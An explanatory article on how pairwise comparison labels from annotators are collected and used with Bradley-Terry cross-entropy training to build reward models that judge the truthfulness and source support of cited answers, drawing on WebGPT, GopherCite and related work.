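# Pairwise comparison labels for training reward models to judge truthfulness and source support

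## What is a pairwise comparison label, and why use one to judge an answer?

A pairwise comparison label records which of two answers to the same question a person judged better, or that the person judged them equally good. Developers of language models collect thousands of these labels and use them to train a second network to score new answers without a person reading each one. When a language model cites web pages for its claims, the person can check the citations before choosing, so the label carries some information about whether the claims are well supported and, less directly, whether they are true.

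Suppose someone asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and a language model writes two answers.

- Answer A: No. The wall is very long but far too narrow to make out at that distance. (Cites a space agency's page: "The wall is long but narrow, and the naked eye cannot make it out from the Moon.")
- Answer B: Yes. It is the only human structure visible from the Moon. (Cites a travel company's page: "The Great Wall is the only human structure you can see from the Moon.")

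A reader looks at both answers and both quotations and picks A. The label is only that choice, with no grade for A or note of what was wrong with B.

### From labels to a better model

An annotator (many papers write "labeler" or "rater") judges the answers in pairs, and each judgement is called a comparison. The policy is the language model that writes the answers. The reward model is a second network that takes a question and an answer and returns one number. It is trained to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher number than the other.

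1. The policy writes two or more answers to each of many questions. Developers have usually trained it on good example answers first, so that its attempts are worth comparing.
2. Annotators compare the answers.
3. Developers train the reward model on the comparisons.
4. Developers use the reward model to get better answers. They can apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy so that its answers score higher. Or they can leave the policy alone, sample n answers to a question and keep the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n.

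They can then go round again with fresh answers from the improved policy.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied this sequence to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted passages from the pages it found. They collected about 21,500 comparisons, used about 16,000 of them to train reward models and kept the rest for evaluation. A reward model is useful here because a single comparison took an annotator around ten minutes. The best WebGPT system sampled 64 answers per question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. A person choosing among 64 answers by knockout would need 63 comparisons, or more than ten hours of work, per question.

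*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system built at DeepMind that backs each answer with a word-for-word quotation. The team repeated the loop four times on questions with short answers and twice more on questions that need an explanation.

### Four things a label can mix together

An annotator who prefers A to B might have any of several reasons. Four of them matter for cited answers:

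- source trustworthiness: how far one can rely on the cited page for this kind of claim (a travel company may be a fine source on opening hours and a poor one on eyesight and astronomy);
- support: whether the cited evidence is enough to back the claim;
- truthfulness: whether the claims are true of the world, whatever the source states;
- overall usefulness: whether the answer helps the person who asked.

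An answer can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. Two more invented answers to the question about the wall illustrate this. Answer C gives the same explanation as A but cites an encyclopaedia passage that mentions only the wall's length. Answer D is the word "No" with A's quotation attached.

| Answer | Trustworthy source? | Support? | True? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
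| B | no | yes | no | no |
| C | yes | no | yes | yes, if the reader takes it on trust |
| D | yes | yes | yes | a little |

B is supported, since its quotation states exactly what the answer claims, but it is false. C is true but unsupported. An annotator choosing between them would need to know whether truth or support takes priority, and the label would not show which one decided the choice.

Written instructions settle some of this, but they differ between projects. Nakano and colleagues counted a claim as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. That definition makes source trustworthiness part of support, and B would fail it. Menick and colleagues told annotators that the evidence must be enough to convince them that the whole answer is true, and that an answer they know to be false is not supported. Under that rule, an annotator who knows the story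 about the wall is a myth would fail B, but one who doesn't know may well pass it. From here on, "support" has the narrow meaning given in the list above unless stated otherwise.

The order of priorities can also change within one project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on comparisons to follow users' requests. OpenAI had annotators put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

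None of these projects required annotators to establish the truth of the answers they labeled. Nakano and colleagues decided against asking annotators to research the facts independently because they thought this would be difficult and subjective. Checking whether a quotation supports a sentence is much less work, but the resulting label is only indirect evidence of truth.

### Why compare and not score?

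One reason to have annotators compare two answers directly, rather than grade each from 1 to 7, is that people use such scales differently. Suppose a generous annotator gives A, the true answer, a 6 and B, the false one, a 5, while a strict annotator gives A a 4 and B a 2. Both think A is better. Yet if the developers pool the grades, the generous annotator's grade for the false answer is higher than the strict annotator's grade for the true one. Direct comparison removes this problem because each annotator's habits apply equally to both answers.

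*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) provides some evidence that people use rating scales differently. The researchers trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and their annotators marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. To pick out the reliable labels, the researchers worked out a separate confidence threshold for each annotator, above which they expected that person to agree with them 80% of the time. Some of the variation between annotators may have been due to skill rather than scale use, but either way the same rating from two annotators could not be treated as equally reliable.

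In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had people judge short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, and they give this as their main reason for using comparisons. They also tested whether comparisons or scores worked better for training, replacing the human with a program with access to every clip's true score. On the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, probably because the scores varied so widely. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

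It is uncertain how much of this applies to long answers with citations. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and annotators spent three to five seconds on each pair, while a WebGPT comparison took ten minutes. The argument about generous and strict graders does apply, and it is probably the better of the two reasons.

Another alternative is to mark answers against a key. This works for "What is the capital of Peru?", but "Why is the sea salty?" has many good answers that share few words, and a bad answer can share many words with a good one. Stiennon and colleagues tested ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap with a reference text, against their annotators' choices between summaries. ROUGE picked the same summary about 57% of the time when the summaries came from an ordinary supervised model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when they came from a model trained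 on human feedback, which wrote better summaries.

Comparing two answers is also easier for an annotator than writing a good one. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it, such as making a one-legged simulated robot do a backflip. The difference in difficulty is smaller for cited answers, since a person can search the web and write one. WebGPT's contractors took about fifteen minutes to write an answer and ten minutes to judge a pair.

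A comparison label doesn't show whether either answer is good. Suppose both answers had claimed that the wall is visible from the Moon, and one was better written. The annotator would pick the better-written one, and the label would be the same as the label for A over B. A tie is also ambiguous, since both answers may be good or both may be bad.

The reward model's scores are also only relative. Training uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and zero has no meaning until someone assigns it one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores after training so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with example answers written by their annotators. After this shift, a positive score means that the model rates an answer above the average human example, which is still a comparison.

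Researchers who need an absolute judgement have to ask for one separately. Menick and colleagues had annotators mark whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported before choosing between the two. For one evaluation, Nakano and colleagues used simplified instructions that covered the case where only one answer appeared on the screen. Annotators then rated that answer from "very bad" to "very good", with "very bad" reserved for an answer worse than no answer at all.

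### Where the method comes from

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, set out how to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings. An observer shown the same pair twice may choose differently, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to estimate how far apart two specimens are. They lie close together on the scale if observers prefer one of them 55% of the time, and far apart if observers prefer it 99% of the time. With enough of these proportions, one can place every specimen on a line, though even in this original method the line's zero point is arbitrary. Thurstone later called the unit of measurement "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but pointed out that the law still allows formal checks of internal consistency.

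Thurstone derived the law for one observer judging many times. He needed a further assumption to extend it to a group, and he thought that assumption was safe as long as the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about particular features of a specimen. Annotators who disagree about whether a missing citation matters more than a clear explanation are arguably split in this way.

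In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave pairwise comparison the form that reward models now use, in which the chance of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A later survey by Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main areas of application. Chess ratings work on the same principle. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) describes the usual purpose as using two-way contests to rate items on a single dimension and rank them. A single dimension is quite natural for chess players, but rating answers this way means combining trustworthiness, support, truth and usefulness into one score.

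Christiano and colleagues brought the Bradley-Terry model into the training of deep neural networks in 2017. A reinforcement learning system needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person can watch, so they trained a reward model on a small sample of human comparisons and used it to supply the rest of the feedback. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of an author's time. Stiennon and colleagues applied the approach to text in 2020 and released 64,832 comparisons of summaries. Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries.

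WebGPT followed in 2021 and added citations. InstructGPT came out a few months later and applied comparisons to general requests. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers at once, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size.

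### Two sets of questions: ELI5 and TruthfulQA

Much of the evidence on cited answers rests on two collections of questions, which test nearly opposite things.

*ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) collected about 270,000 threads from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations, and used the highest-voted reply in each as the reference answer. Nearly half of the questions start with "why", and the answers average 130 words. The dataset illustrates the lack of an answer key, since 63% of the threads contain at least one other reply that passed the same voting threshold. WebGPT's developers took 98% of their comparisons from ELI5 questions. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) uses the dataset for about 10,400 training questions and 1,056 test questions.

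A high-voted Reddit reply is a popular explanation but may be wrong, so beating it is better evidence that people like an answer than that the answer is true. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests truth directly, with 817 short questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. Some people would answer these questions wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. A claim has to be literally true of the real world, so one that holds only within a tradition or belief system, like astrology, counts as false.

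An answer is truthful on this test if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" always passes. Lin and colleagues therefore also scored whether answers were informative. In 2021, the best model they tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 21%. A human participant with internet access scored 94% and 87%, respectively.

WebGPT did better, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. However, it had learned from comparisons on ELI5, and TruthfulQA questions were unlike most of what its annotators had judged. In one failure that Nakano and colleagues selected as an example, WebGPT was asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success. It replied that a wish can come true "by the power of thought" and quoted a web page it had found.

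## How do annotators compare two answers and their sources?

WebGPT and GopherCite both showed annotators the evidence beside the answer, and annotators didn't have to look anything up to label the training data. WebGPT's annotators had to decide which sources to trust and what counts as common knowledge. GopherCite's annotators had a simpler task. They decided whether to tick each of two boxes for each answer, then chose between the answers.

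### WebGPT's seven steps

A WebGPT annotator saw a question and two answers, each with numbered references. A reference consisted of a web page's title, its domain name and the passage that the model had quoted from it. Nakano and colleagues set out seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or if nobody should answer it. A flag ends the comparison.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
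3. Rate the trustworthiness of any reference that the answer relies on.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Do steps 2 to 4 again for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on separate points: how much unsupported and irrelevant information they contain, how useful the information at each level of support is, and how coherent they are.
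7. Weigh everything up and rate which answer is more useful overall.

A published WebGPT answer illustrates steps 3 and 4. The question, from ELI5, was why we decided that certain words are "bad". The model had collected five passages: three from one page of a Vermont radio station's site, one from a University of Virginia news site and one from the language-learning company Babbel. The answer cites only two passages, both from the radio station's page, so an annotator at step 3 would presumably have had only that page to rate.

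At step 4 the annotator would go through the claims. The answer states that no single reason explains why some words are bad, and the passage it cites makes the same point in nearly the same words. The quotations don't include the opening claim, that we have all learned not to use certain words in public, so it counts as supported only if the annotator thinks it is common knowledge.

Steps 6 and 7 use the same five options: A much better, A better, equally good, B better, B much better. For the final rating, Nakano and colleagues encouraged annotators to use their best judgement while roughly following five criteria, with the most important first:

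1. whether the answer contains unsupported information;
2. whether it answers the core question;
3. whether it adds other helpful information, even if this doesn't answer the question directly;
4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors;
5. how much irrelevant information it contains (this can move up the list in extreme cases).

Support ranks above answering the question in the order of criteria. Read literally, that order would favor a thin answer with a citation for every sentence over a full answer with one unsupported aside. I doubt many annotators went that far, since they were rating "overall usefulness" and the order was only a rough guide.

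For most of the project, Nakano and colleagues required every step in 10% of comparisons and only the final rating in the other 90%. The average of ten minutes per comparison covers both kinds. Towards the end, they dropped the flags for bad questions, which they felt annotators were overusing, and required ratings for unsupported information and coherence in every comparison. They trained the reward model on the final rating alone, so the earlier steps could affect it only by changing how carefully annotators compared the answers before choosing.

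Comparing two answers and their sources was slower and more complex than conventional labelling tasks, which are quick and repetitive. Nakano and colleagues didn't think they could easily split the comparison into much simpler tasks, but they considered this a promising direction for later research.

### Why annotators did no research of their own

Nakano and colleagues had annotators judge support instead of truth partly because checking facts is hard. Claims can be technical, subjective or vague, and assessing them often takes expertise, even with a search engine. For example, an answer might say that salt melts ice on roads by lowering the freezing point of water. An annotator who doesn't know chemistry can check whether a quotation states this, but may struggle to tell a correct explanation from a subtly wrong one.

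Nakano and colleagues also wanted annotators to agree more often. Two people who research a claim separately may read different pages and reach different conclusions. Giving them the same quotations means they at least start from the same evidence. It is also easier to write an unambiguous procedure for checking a claim against its sources than for establishing whether it is true. More consistent labels are more informative, so developers need fewer of them. The argument is plausible, but Nakano and colleagues didn't support it with an experiment comparing the two kinds of instruction.

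Nakano and colleagues asked annotators to check facts independently in one evaluation, which compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted Reddit replies. Reddit replies rarely have citations, so the researchers removed the references from WebGPT's answers to make the two look more alike. They hired new annotators who had never seen the detailed instructions and asked them to use a search engine to check any claim that wasn't obvious to them. If the right answer depended on when the question was asked, an answer counted as accurate if it had been accurate at some point in the previous ten years. The researchers put less weight on this evaluation than on comparisons with references, partly because facts are hard to check without them.

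In its announcement of WebGPT, OpenAI listed three questions about judging answers that it had found difficult: what makes a source reliable, which claims are obvious enough to need no support, and how to weigh factual accuracy against qualities such as coherence. Nakano and colleagues had to settle these before annotators could start work, and they didn't expect everyone to agree with their choices. OpenAI doubted that WebGPT had learned much of this nuance, since it still made basic errors.

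### Who labelled WebGPT's answers

Nakano and colleagues collected comparisons and example answers from 56 contractors. Ten freelancers from the hiring site Upwork provided about a quarter of the data, and 46 people working through Surge AI, a data-labelling company, provided the rest. Most of the contractors had at least an undergraduate degree.

Just five people provided around half of the data. If they also made half of the comparisons, each made about 2,150 on average, which would take about 360 hours at ten minutes per comparison. One person's view on, for example, whether newspapers are reliable about medicine could therefore have influenced about a tenth of the labels.

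Candidates first did a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and gave the same ones to every annotator to monitor how often annotators agreed with the researchers and with each other. Annotators worked from a video and a detailed instruction document. They earned an hourly wage rather than a fee per task, so they had less reason to rush.

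The researchers also surveyed everyone who had completed at least 32 tasks, collecting 41 sets of ratings over three rounds. The vast majority of respondents enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though a significant minority found it repetitive. The researchers also asked whether they had found any shortcuts, which mattered because they could skip most of the steps in nine out of ten comparisons.

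### GopherCite's two questions

Menick and colleagues showed annotators each GopherCite answer in a blue box, with its single quotation and the title of the source page in a grey box next to it. They left out the page's URL because they wanted annotators to judge the quotation by itself. The instructions told annotators not to use Google or any other outside tool, and warned them that the answers came from an untrustworthy model and might even be lies.

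For each answer, the annotator decided whether to tick two boxes:

- **Plausible:** the answer is "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation". It fails if it is off-topic or incoherent, or if the annotator can't tell whether it makes sense as a reply.
- **Supported:** the quotation has to be enough to "convince you that the whole answer is true". The answer fails if the annotator knows it to be false or would need more information to be convinced. It also fails if the evidence has no bearing on the question or the answer, which annotators could judge from the page's title as well as the quotation.

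The annotator then chose between the answers. If only one had both ticks, the annotator was supposed to prefer it. Otherwise the annotator could choose either, and Menick and colleagues suggested favouring answers that were more helpful, took less reading or used more natural English.

Annotators who couldn't choose between the two answers could mark both as good, both as bad, or say they were unsure. A researcher who looks at the data later can then distinguish these cases, which a single "tie" option would not allow. Annotators also had to justify each choice in at least seven words.

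Some of the published ratings show how strictly annotators can apply the word "whole". Asked to name a West Yorkshire town on the River Aire with a rugby league team, GopherCite answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the town's team, the Castleford Tigers. The answer was marked plausible but not supported, presumably because the quotation mentions neither West Yorkshire nor the river.

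Other ratings were more lenient. GopherCite was asked what makes Swiss watches so sought after, and it answered that they cover the entire price range, from entry-level to luxury models. This answer got both ticks, even though the quotation confirms the price range but doesn't give it as a reason why people want the watches.

Annotators had no box for marking whether a source was trustworthy. The instructions described all evidence as quotations from Wikipedia and told annotators to assume that Wikipedia is always correct. This description fits much of the data on short factual questions, for which Menick and colleagues restricted the search to Wikipedia. For ELI5 questions, however, GopherCite could quote from almost anywhere on the web except Reddit, and its developers took no specific steps to deal with untrustworthy pages.

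### Screening for agreement with the researchers

Menick and colleagues recruited annotators from a crowdsourcing platform and kept only those who tended to agree with the researchers. Candidates had to be in the UK, speak English as a first language and have at least an undergraduate degree.

In the first round, 100 candidates rated 20 comparisons that the researchers had already rated themselves. To pass, a candidate had to match the researchers at least 85% of the time on each of the two boxes (leaving out ties) and on the overall preference. Of the 100, 24 passed. Three more rounds brought the pool to 113 people, who supplied all the human labels used for training.

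Twenty comparisons is a small test. Someone who agrees with the researchers' preferences 80% of the time has about a 41% chance of matching at least 17 of the 20, which is enough to pass that part. Requiring good results on the two boxes as well makes the screen stricter, but the screen still selects for the researchers' own reading of the instructions, including any mistakes in it. If the researchers were too lenient about quotations like the one on Swiss watches, they would have favoured annotators who were lenient in the same way.

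Annotators began each new round of work with four easy examples, then saw the right answers and the reasons for them. The examples trained annotators and checked their attention, and the researchers discarded the data of anyone who got fewer than three right. About 85% of people passed. For evaluations, several people rated each answer and the researchers took the majority view. An answer failed if the vote on whether it was both supported and plausible was tied.

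Menick and colleagues generated about 17% of GopherCite's 33,242 training comparisons automatically instead of collecting them from these annotators. They used FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which people had marked claims as supported or refuted by Wikipedia passages. Some of these pairs contain the same answer twice, once with a genuine supporting quotation and once with random sentences, and the label favours the genuine quotation. Since only the evidence differs, the label can't reflect anything else about the answers. The researchers rated 50 of the generated comparisons by hand and agreed with 87% of the automatic labels.

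### An example: do carrots improve eyesight?

Nakano and colleagues included "Do carrots help people see in the dark?" in a small experiment on common misconceptions. Suppose an annotator gets a similar question, "Do carrots improve eyesight?", with two invented answers:

- First answer: Not if you already eat well. The body makes vitamin A from the beta-carotene in carrots, and a severe lack of vitamin A can cause night blindness. But if you get enough of it, extra carrots won't sharpen your sight. (Cites a hospital's page: "The body makes vitamin A from the beta-carotene in carrots. A severe lack of vitamin A can cause night blindness.")
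- Second answer: Yes. The body makes vitamin A from the beta-carotene in carrots, and eating them every day improves your eyesight. (Cites a carrot growers' association: "Your body makes vitamin A from the beta-carotene in carrots. Eating them every day improves your eyesight.")

The first answer is closer to the truth, but its main claim isn't in the quotation. The second is wrong for most people with an adequate diet, though its quotation supports all of its claims.

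Under WebGPT's procedure, annotators are unlikely to flag the question at step 1. Nakano and colleagues also wrote a version that assumes the myth is true: "How many carrots should a person eat to see in the dark?" Some annotators might flag this version as nonsensical, while others would want an answer that corrects the myth.

At step 3, the hospital's page is easy to rate. The growers' page is harder, because the growers presumably know what carrots contain but also profit from the claim about eyesight. A single trustworthiness rating would have to cover both their knowledge and their financial interest.

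At step 4, the annotator has to decide whether the first answer's claim that extra carrots won't help is supported. The quotation doesn't cover it, so it counts as supported only if it is common knowledge. An annotator who has read about the carrot myth may well think it is, while one whose parents told them to eat carrots for their eyes probably won't.

These two decisions largely determine the overall rating, since unsupported information is the first criterion.

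| Is it common knowledge that extra carrots don't help? | Are the growers reliable on eyesight? | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | First answer, since only the second contains unsupported information |
| no | yes | Second answer, since only the first contains unsupported information |
| no | no | Unclear, since the main claim of each answer is unsupported |
| yes | yes | Hard to hold consistently, since the two claims conflict |

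Under GopherCite's procedure, both answers are plausible, but the first probably isn't supported, because the quotation alone can't convince anyone that extra carrots don't help. The definition of support has no exception for common knowledge, so annotators who already know this aren't supposed to let it make up for the missing evidence. An answer they know to be false does count as unsupported.

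An annotator who knows that the claim is a myth will fail the second answer. Neither answer then has both ticks, so the annotator is free to prefer the first. An annotator who doesn't know may find the quotation convincing and tick both boxes for the second answer, and the instructions then require them to prefer it. The growers' commercial interest matters only if it makes the annotator doubt the quotation.

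A careful annotator could therefore follow either set of instructions and still prefer the false answer. WebGPT would at least have prompted the annotator to consider whether the growers were a good source, although that step was optional in most comparisons.

### More recent instructions

In some more recent projects, annotators judge citations to evaluate AI systems but don't choose between two answers. Several of these projects are part of the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

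In TREC's *Guidelines for Evaluating the Answers and References Generated by LLMs*, written for a 2024 task on clinical questions, annotators first judge the whole answer, then each sentence and its references. WebGPT's annotators worked in the opposite order so that what they found in the references could inform their overall rating. Judging the whole answer first may make it easier to separate its general quality from the quality of its citations.

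DRAGUN, a 2025 TREC task, was about helping readers assess the trustworthiness of news articles. It drew on lateral reading, in which the reader leaves the page to see what other sources report about its claims and its publisher. Nakano and colleagues decided against this kind of independent research. In the carrot example, a few minutes of it would probably turn up pages that contradict the growers.

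DRAGUN's assessors wrote a list of important questions and short answers for each article, and used these lists to evaluate the competing systems' reports. They could therefore reuse their research on one article to evaluate many reports. This would have been harder for WebGPT's developers, because their comparisons covered thousands of different questions.

*SourceBench*, by Jin, Liu and colleagues, rates the web pages that AI systems cite on eight metrics, including relevance, factual accuracy, objectivity, freshness, authority and clarity. The benchmark covers 100 real queries and includes human labels. The growers' page might score well on relevance, freshness and clarity but badly on objectivity, and a single trustworthiness rating would hide that difference. To score the page's factual accuracy, an annotator would need to know whether carrots improve eyesight.

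## How does cross-entropy training turn comparisons into a reward model?

A reward model is a language model that returns a score instead of predicting the next word. During training, developers run it on both answers in a comparison and convert the gap between the two scores into a probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. They then adjust the model so that this probability fits the annotator's label a little better.

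### The network and its input

A language model converts text into a long list of numbers, and its last layer uses that list to give a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that returns a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the new layer as a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. In the largest GPT-3 the list has 12,288 entries, so the new layer needs about that many weights, compared with 175 billion in the whole network. Almost all of a reward model's ability to read a question and its sources therefore comes from the original language model, although developers usually adjust that model during training too.

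Nakano and colleagues started from WebGPT models already trained to imitate human demonstrations, and they paired each policy with a reward model of the same size. Menick and colleagues used a model with 7 billion parameters to score the answers of GopherCite, which has 280 billion parameters.

WebGPT's reward model received a single text containing the question, then the quotations with their page titles and domain names, then the answer. GopherCite's received the question and a response made up of an answer, a page title and one quotation. The policy had read much longer extracts from the source pages, but Menick and colleagues left these out so that the reward model would have the same evidence as the annotators. This makes sense, since a label can only depend on what the annotator saw, but it also means that neither the annotator nor the reward model can detect a quotation taken out of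 context. For example, if a page states that many people wrongly believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the policy quotes only "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon", the reward model's input lacks the words that reverse the meaning.

The reward model also scores each answer without access to the other, whereas an annotator can go back and forth between the two. The comparison enters only through the training objective.

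### From two scores to a probability

Let r_A and r_B be the scores of answers A and B, and let d = r_A − r_B be the gap between them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

| Score gap d | Probability that the annotator prefers A |
|---|---|
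| −2 | 11.9% |
| −1 | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% |

Each extra point of reward for A multiplies the odds in A's favour by e, or about 2.72. Nakano and colleagues call these rewards Elo scores, after the chess ratings, but one point of reward equals about 174 points of chess rating.

### The loss and its gradient

The label y is 1 if the annotator prefers A, 0 if the annotator prefers B, and 0.5 for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one comparison is

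−y·log σ(d) − (1 − y)·log(1 − σ(d))

with natural logarithms. When y is 1, the second term disappears and the loss is the negative log of the probability that the reward model gave to A. When y is 0, only the second term remains. The loss is close to zero if the model gave a high probability to the annotator's actual choice, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Minimising the total loss is the same as looking for the scores that make the whole set of labels most probable.

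To reduce the loss, training needs to know how it changes with d. The derivative of σ(d) is σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so the first term of the loss contributes −y(1 − σ(d)) and the second contributes (1 − y)σ(d). These add up to

σ(d) − y

which is simply the predicted probability minus the label.

In the Great Wall example, answer A is true and cites a space agency, while answer B is false and cites a travel company. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2 partway through training, the gap is 1, so the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.731.

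| Annotator's choice | y | Loss | Gradient | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A | 1 | 0.313 | −0.269 | A goes up, B goes down |
| Prefers B | 0 | 1.313 | 0.731 | A goes down, B goes up |
| Tie | 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.231 | A goes down, B goes up, but less |

Training moves d against the gradient. If it could change the two scores directly, with a step size of 0.1, a label for A would move them to 1.227 and 0.173, a label for B to 1.127 and 0.273, and a tie to 1.177 and 0.223. The label for B has the largest effect because it is furthest from the model's prediction. Mistaken labels can therefore do a lot of harm. With a gap of 5 points, a label that matches the model's prediction has a gradient of only −0.007, while one that contradicts it has a gradient of 0.993.

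Training changes the network's weights, not the scores directly, so one comparison shifts the scores of many other answers, which is how a reward model generalises. A label for A over B might strengthen weights that respond to a close match between quotation and answer, and an answer on another topic with a well-matched quotation would then score higher too. But A also differs from B in length, wording and the kind of website it cites, so the same label can strengthen weights that respond to those differences. If annotators' preferred answers tend to be longer, for example, the network can learn to give longer answers higher scores.

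With enough labels for the same pair, the score gap d would settle where σ(d) matches the share of annotators who preferred A. If 73 out of 100 preferred A, the gradients would cancel out at a gap of almost exactly 1, where σ(d) is 0.73. If all 100 preferred A, the gradients would never cancel out, because widening the gap would always reduce the loss. A network that sees a single label for each pair has the same incentive to widen every gap, and with enough passes through the data it can memorise individual labels. Nakano and colleagues allowed for up to six passes but stopped after one for all three sizes of reward model, based on accuracy on held-out comparisons.

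They also reduced the five options for the overall rating to three. "A much better" and "A better" both became y = 1, so strong and slight preferences had the same effect on training. The public version of the dataset keeps the strength of each preference as a number from −1 to 1.

### Ties

Nakano and colleagues trained on ties as soft labels of 50%, and Menick and colleagues did the equivalent. The loss for a tie is then

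−½·log σ(d) − ½·log(1 − σ(d))

and its gradient is σ(d) − 0.5. This is negative when B has the higher score and positive when A does, so training always moves the two scores closer together. The loss is lowest when they are equal, at 0.693. It rises to 0.813 at a gap of 1 and 1.127 at a gap of 2. It can't reach zero, because the model has to give some probability to each answer and neither one fully matches the label.

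Two ties have the same effect on the scores as one label for A and one for B. A soft label is therefore the same for a pair that all annotators find equal and a pair on which they split evenly.

The Bradley-Terry model itself has no room for ties, since the probabilities of preferring A and preferring B already add up to 1. Statisticians proposed two extensions that give ties a probability of their own:

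- **Rao and Kupper (1967)** assumed that people can't perceive very small differences and declare a tie when the difference falls below some threshold α. The probability of preferring A becomes σ(d − α), the probability of preferring B becomes σ(−d − α), and the rest goes to ties.
- **Davidson (1970)** made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the other two probabilities. This keeps the odds of A over B at e^d, as in the original model, while Rao and Kupper's version changes them.

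Each extension has one parameter that sets how common ties are. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, chose values at which two equally good answers tie half of the time. With those values, the scores of 1.2 and 0.2 lead to the following predictions:

| Model | Prefers A | Prefers B | Tie | Gradient if the label is a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
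| Bradley-Terry with soft labels | 0.731 | 0.269 | none | 0.231 |
| Rao-Kupper | 0.475 | 0.109 | 0.415 | 0.366 |
| Davidson | 0.387 | 0.143 | 0.470 | 0.122 |

All three move the scores closer together after a tie, but Rao and Kupper's model does so three times as strongly as Davidson's. The parameter's value also matters, and *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) describes how to learn it from the data along with the other weights instead of fixing it in advance.

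Chen and colleagues tested both extensions on translation and summarisation using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. For translation, they generated 32 versions of each sentence and scored them with an automatic measure of quality. They used the best and worst versions as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs made the translations worse with ordinary DPO, but not with either extension.

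This is limited evidence against soft labels. Ordinary DPO needs a winner for every pair, so Chen and colleagues labelled the slightly higher-scoring translation in each tied pair as the winner. The experiment shows that forcing a choice between near-equal answers can be harmful, but neither WebGPT nor GopherCite forced one. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied a Bradley-Terry model with ties to learning rewards and also reported benefits. Neither experiment involved annotators checking citations, a task in which tied answers may fail in different ways rather than be almost the same.

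Some developers avoid the problem by discarding ties. Chen and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar responses before applying DPO. Doing so would waste a lot of work when each label takes ten minutes.

### What a score does and doesn't identify

Annotators only compare answers to the same question, so the loss doesn't depend on how scores for one question compare with scores for another. Developers could add a different constant to each question's scores without changing the loss.

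Suppose the answers about the Great Wall score 1.2 and 0.2, and two false answers about carrots score 6.2 and 5.2. The gap is 1 in both pairs, so if annotators preferred the higher-scoring answer each time, the loss is 0.313 for each pair, and no label in the dataset conflicts with these scores. Yet both false answers about carrots score far above the true answer about the wall. A raw score therefore doesn't measure truth, and a developer can't assume that answers above a threshold such as 3 are probably correct.

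The gap between the scores of two answers to the same question reflects how often annotators would prefer the higher-scoring answer, not how likely that answer is to be true. A gap of 3 always means the model predicts they would prefer it about 95% of the time. If 95% of annotators chose the false answer because they believed the myth about the wall, a perfectly trained reward model would score it about 3 points above the true one.

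In practice, scores may still be partly comparable across questions, because the network uses the same weights for all of them. Menick and colleagues relied on this when they had GopherCite reply "I don't know" if its best answer scored below a threshold, which was the same for every question. When it attempted about 70% of the questions, annotators judged about 90% of its answers to short factual questions to be both plausible and supported, up from 80% when it attempted them all. On ELI5 questions, the figure rose from 67% to 80%.

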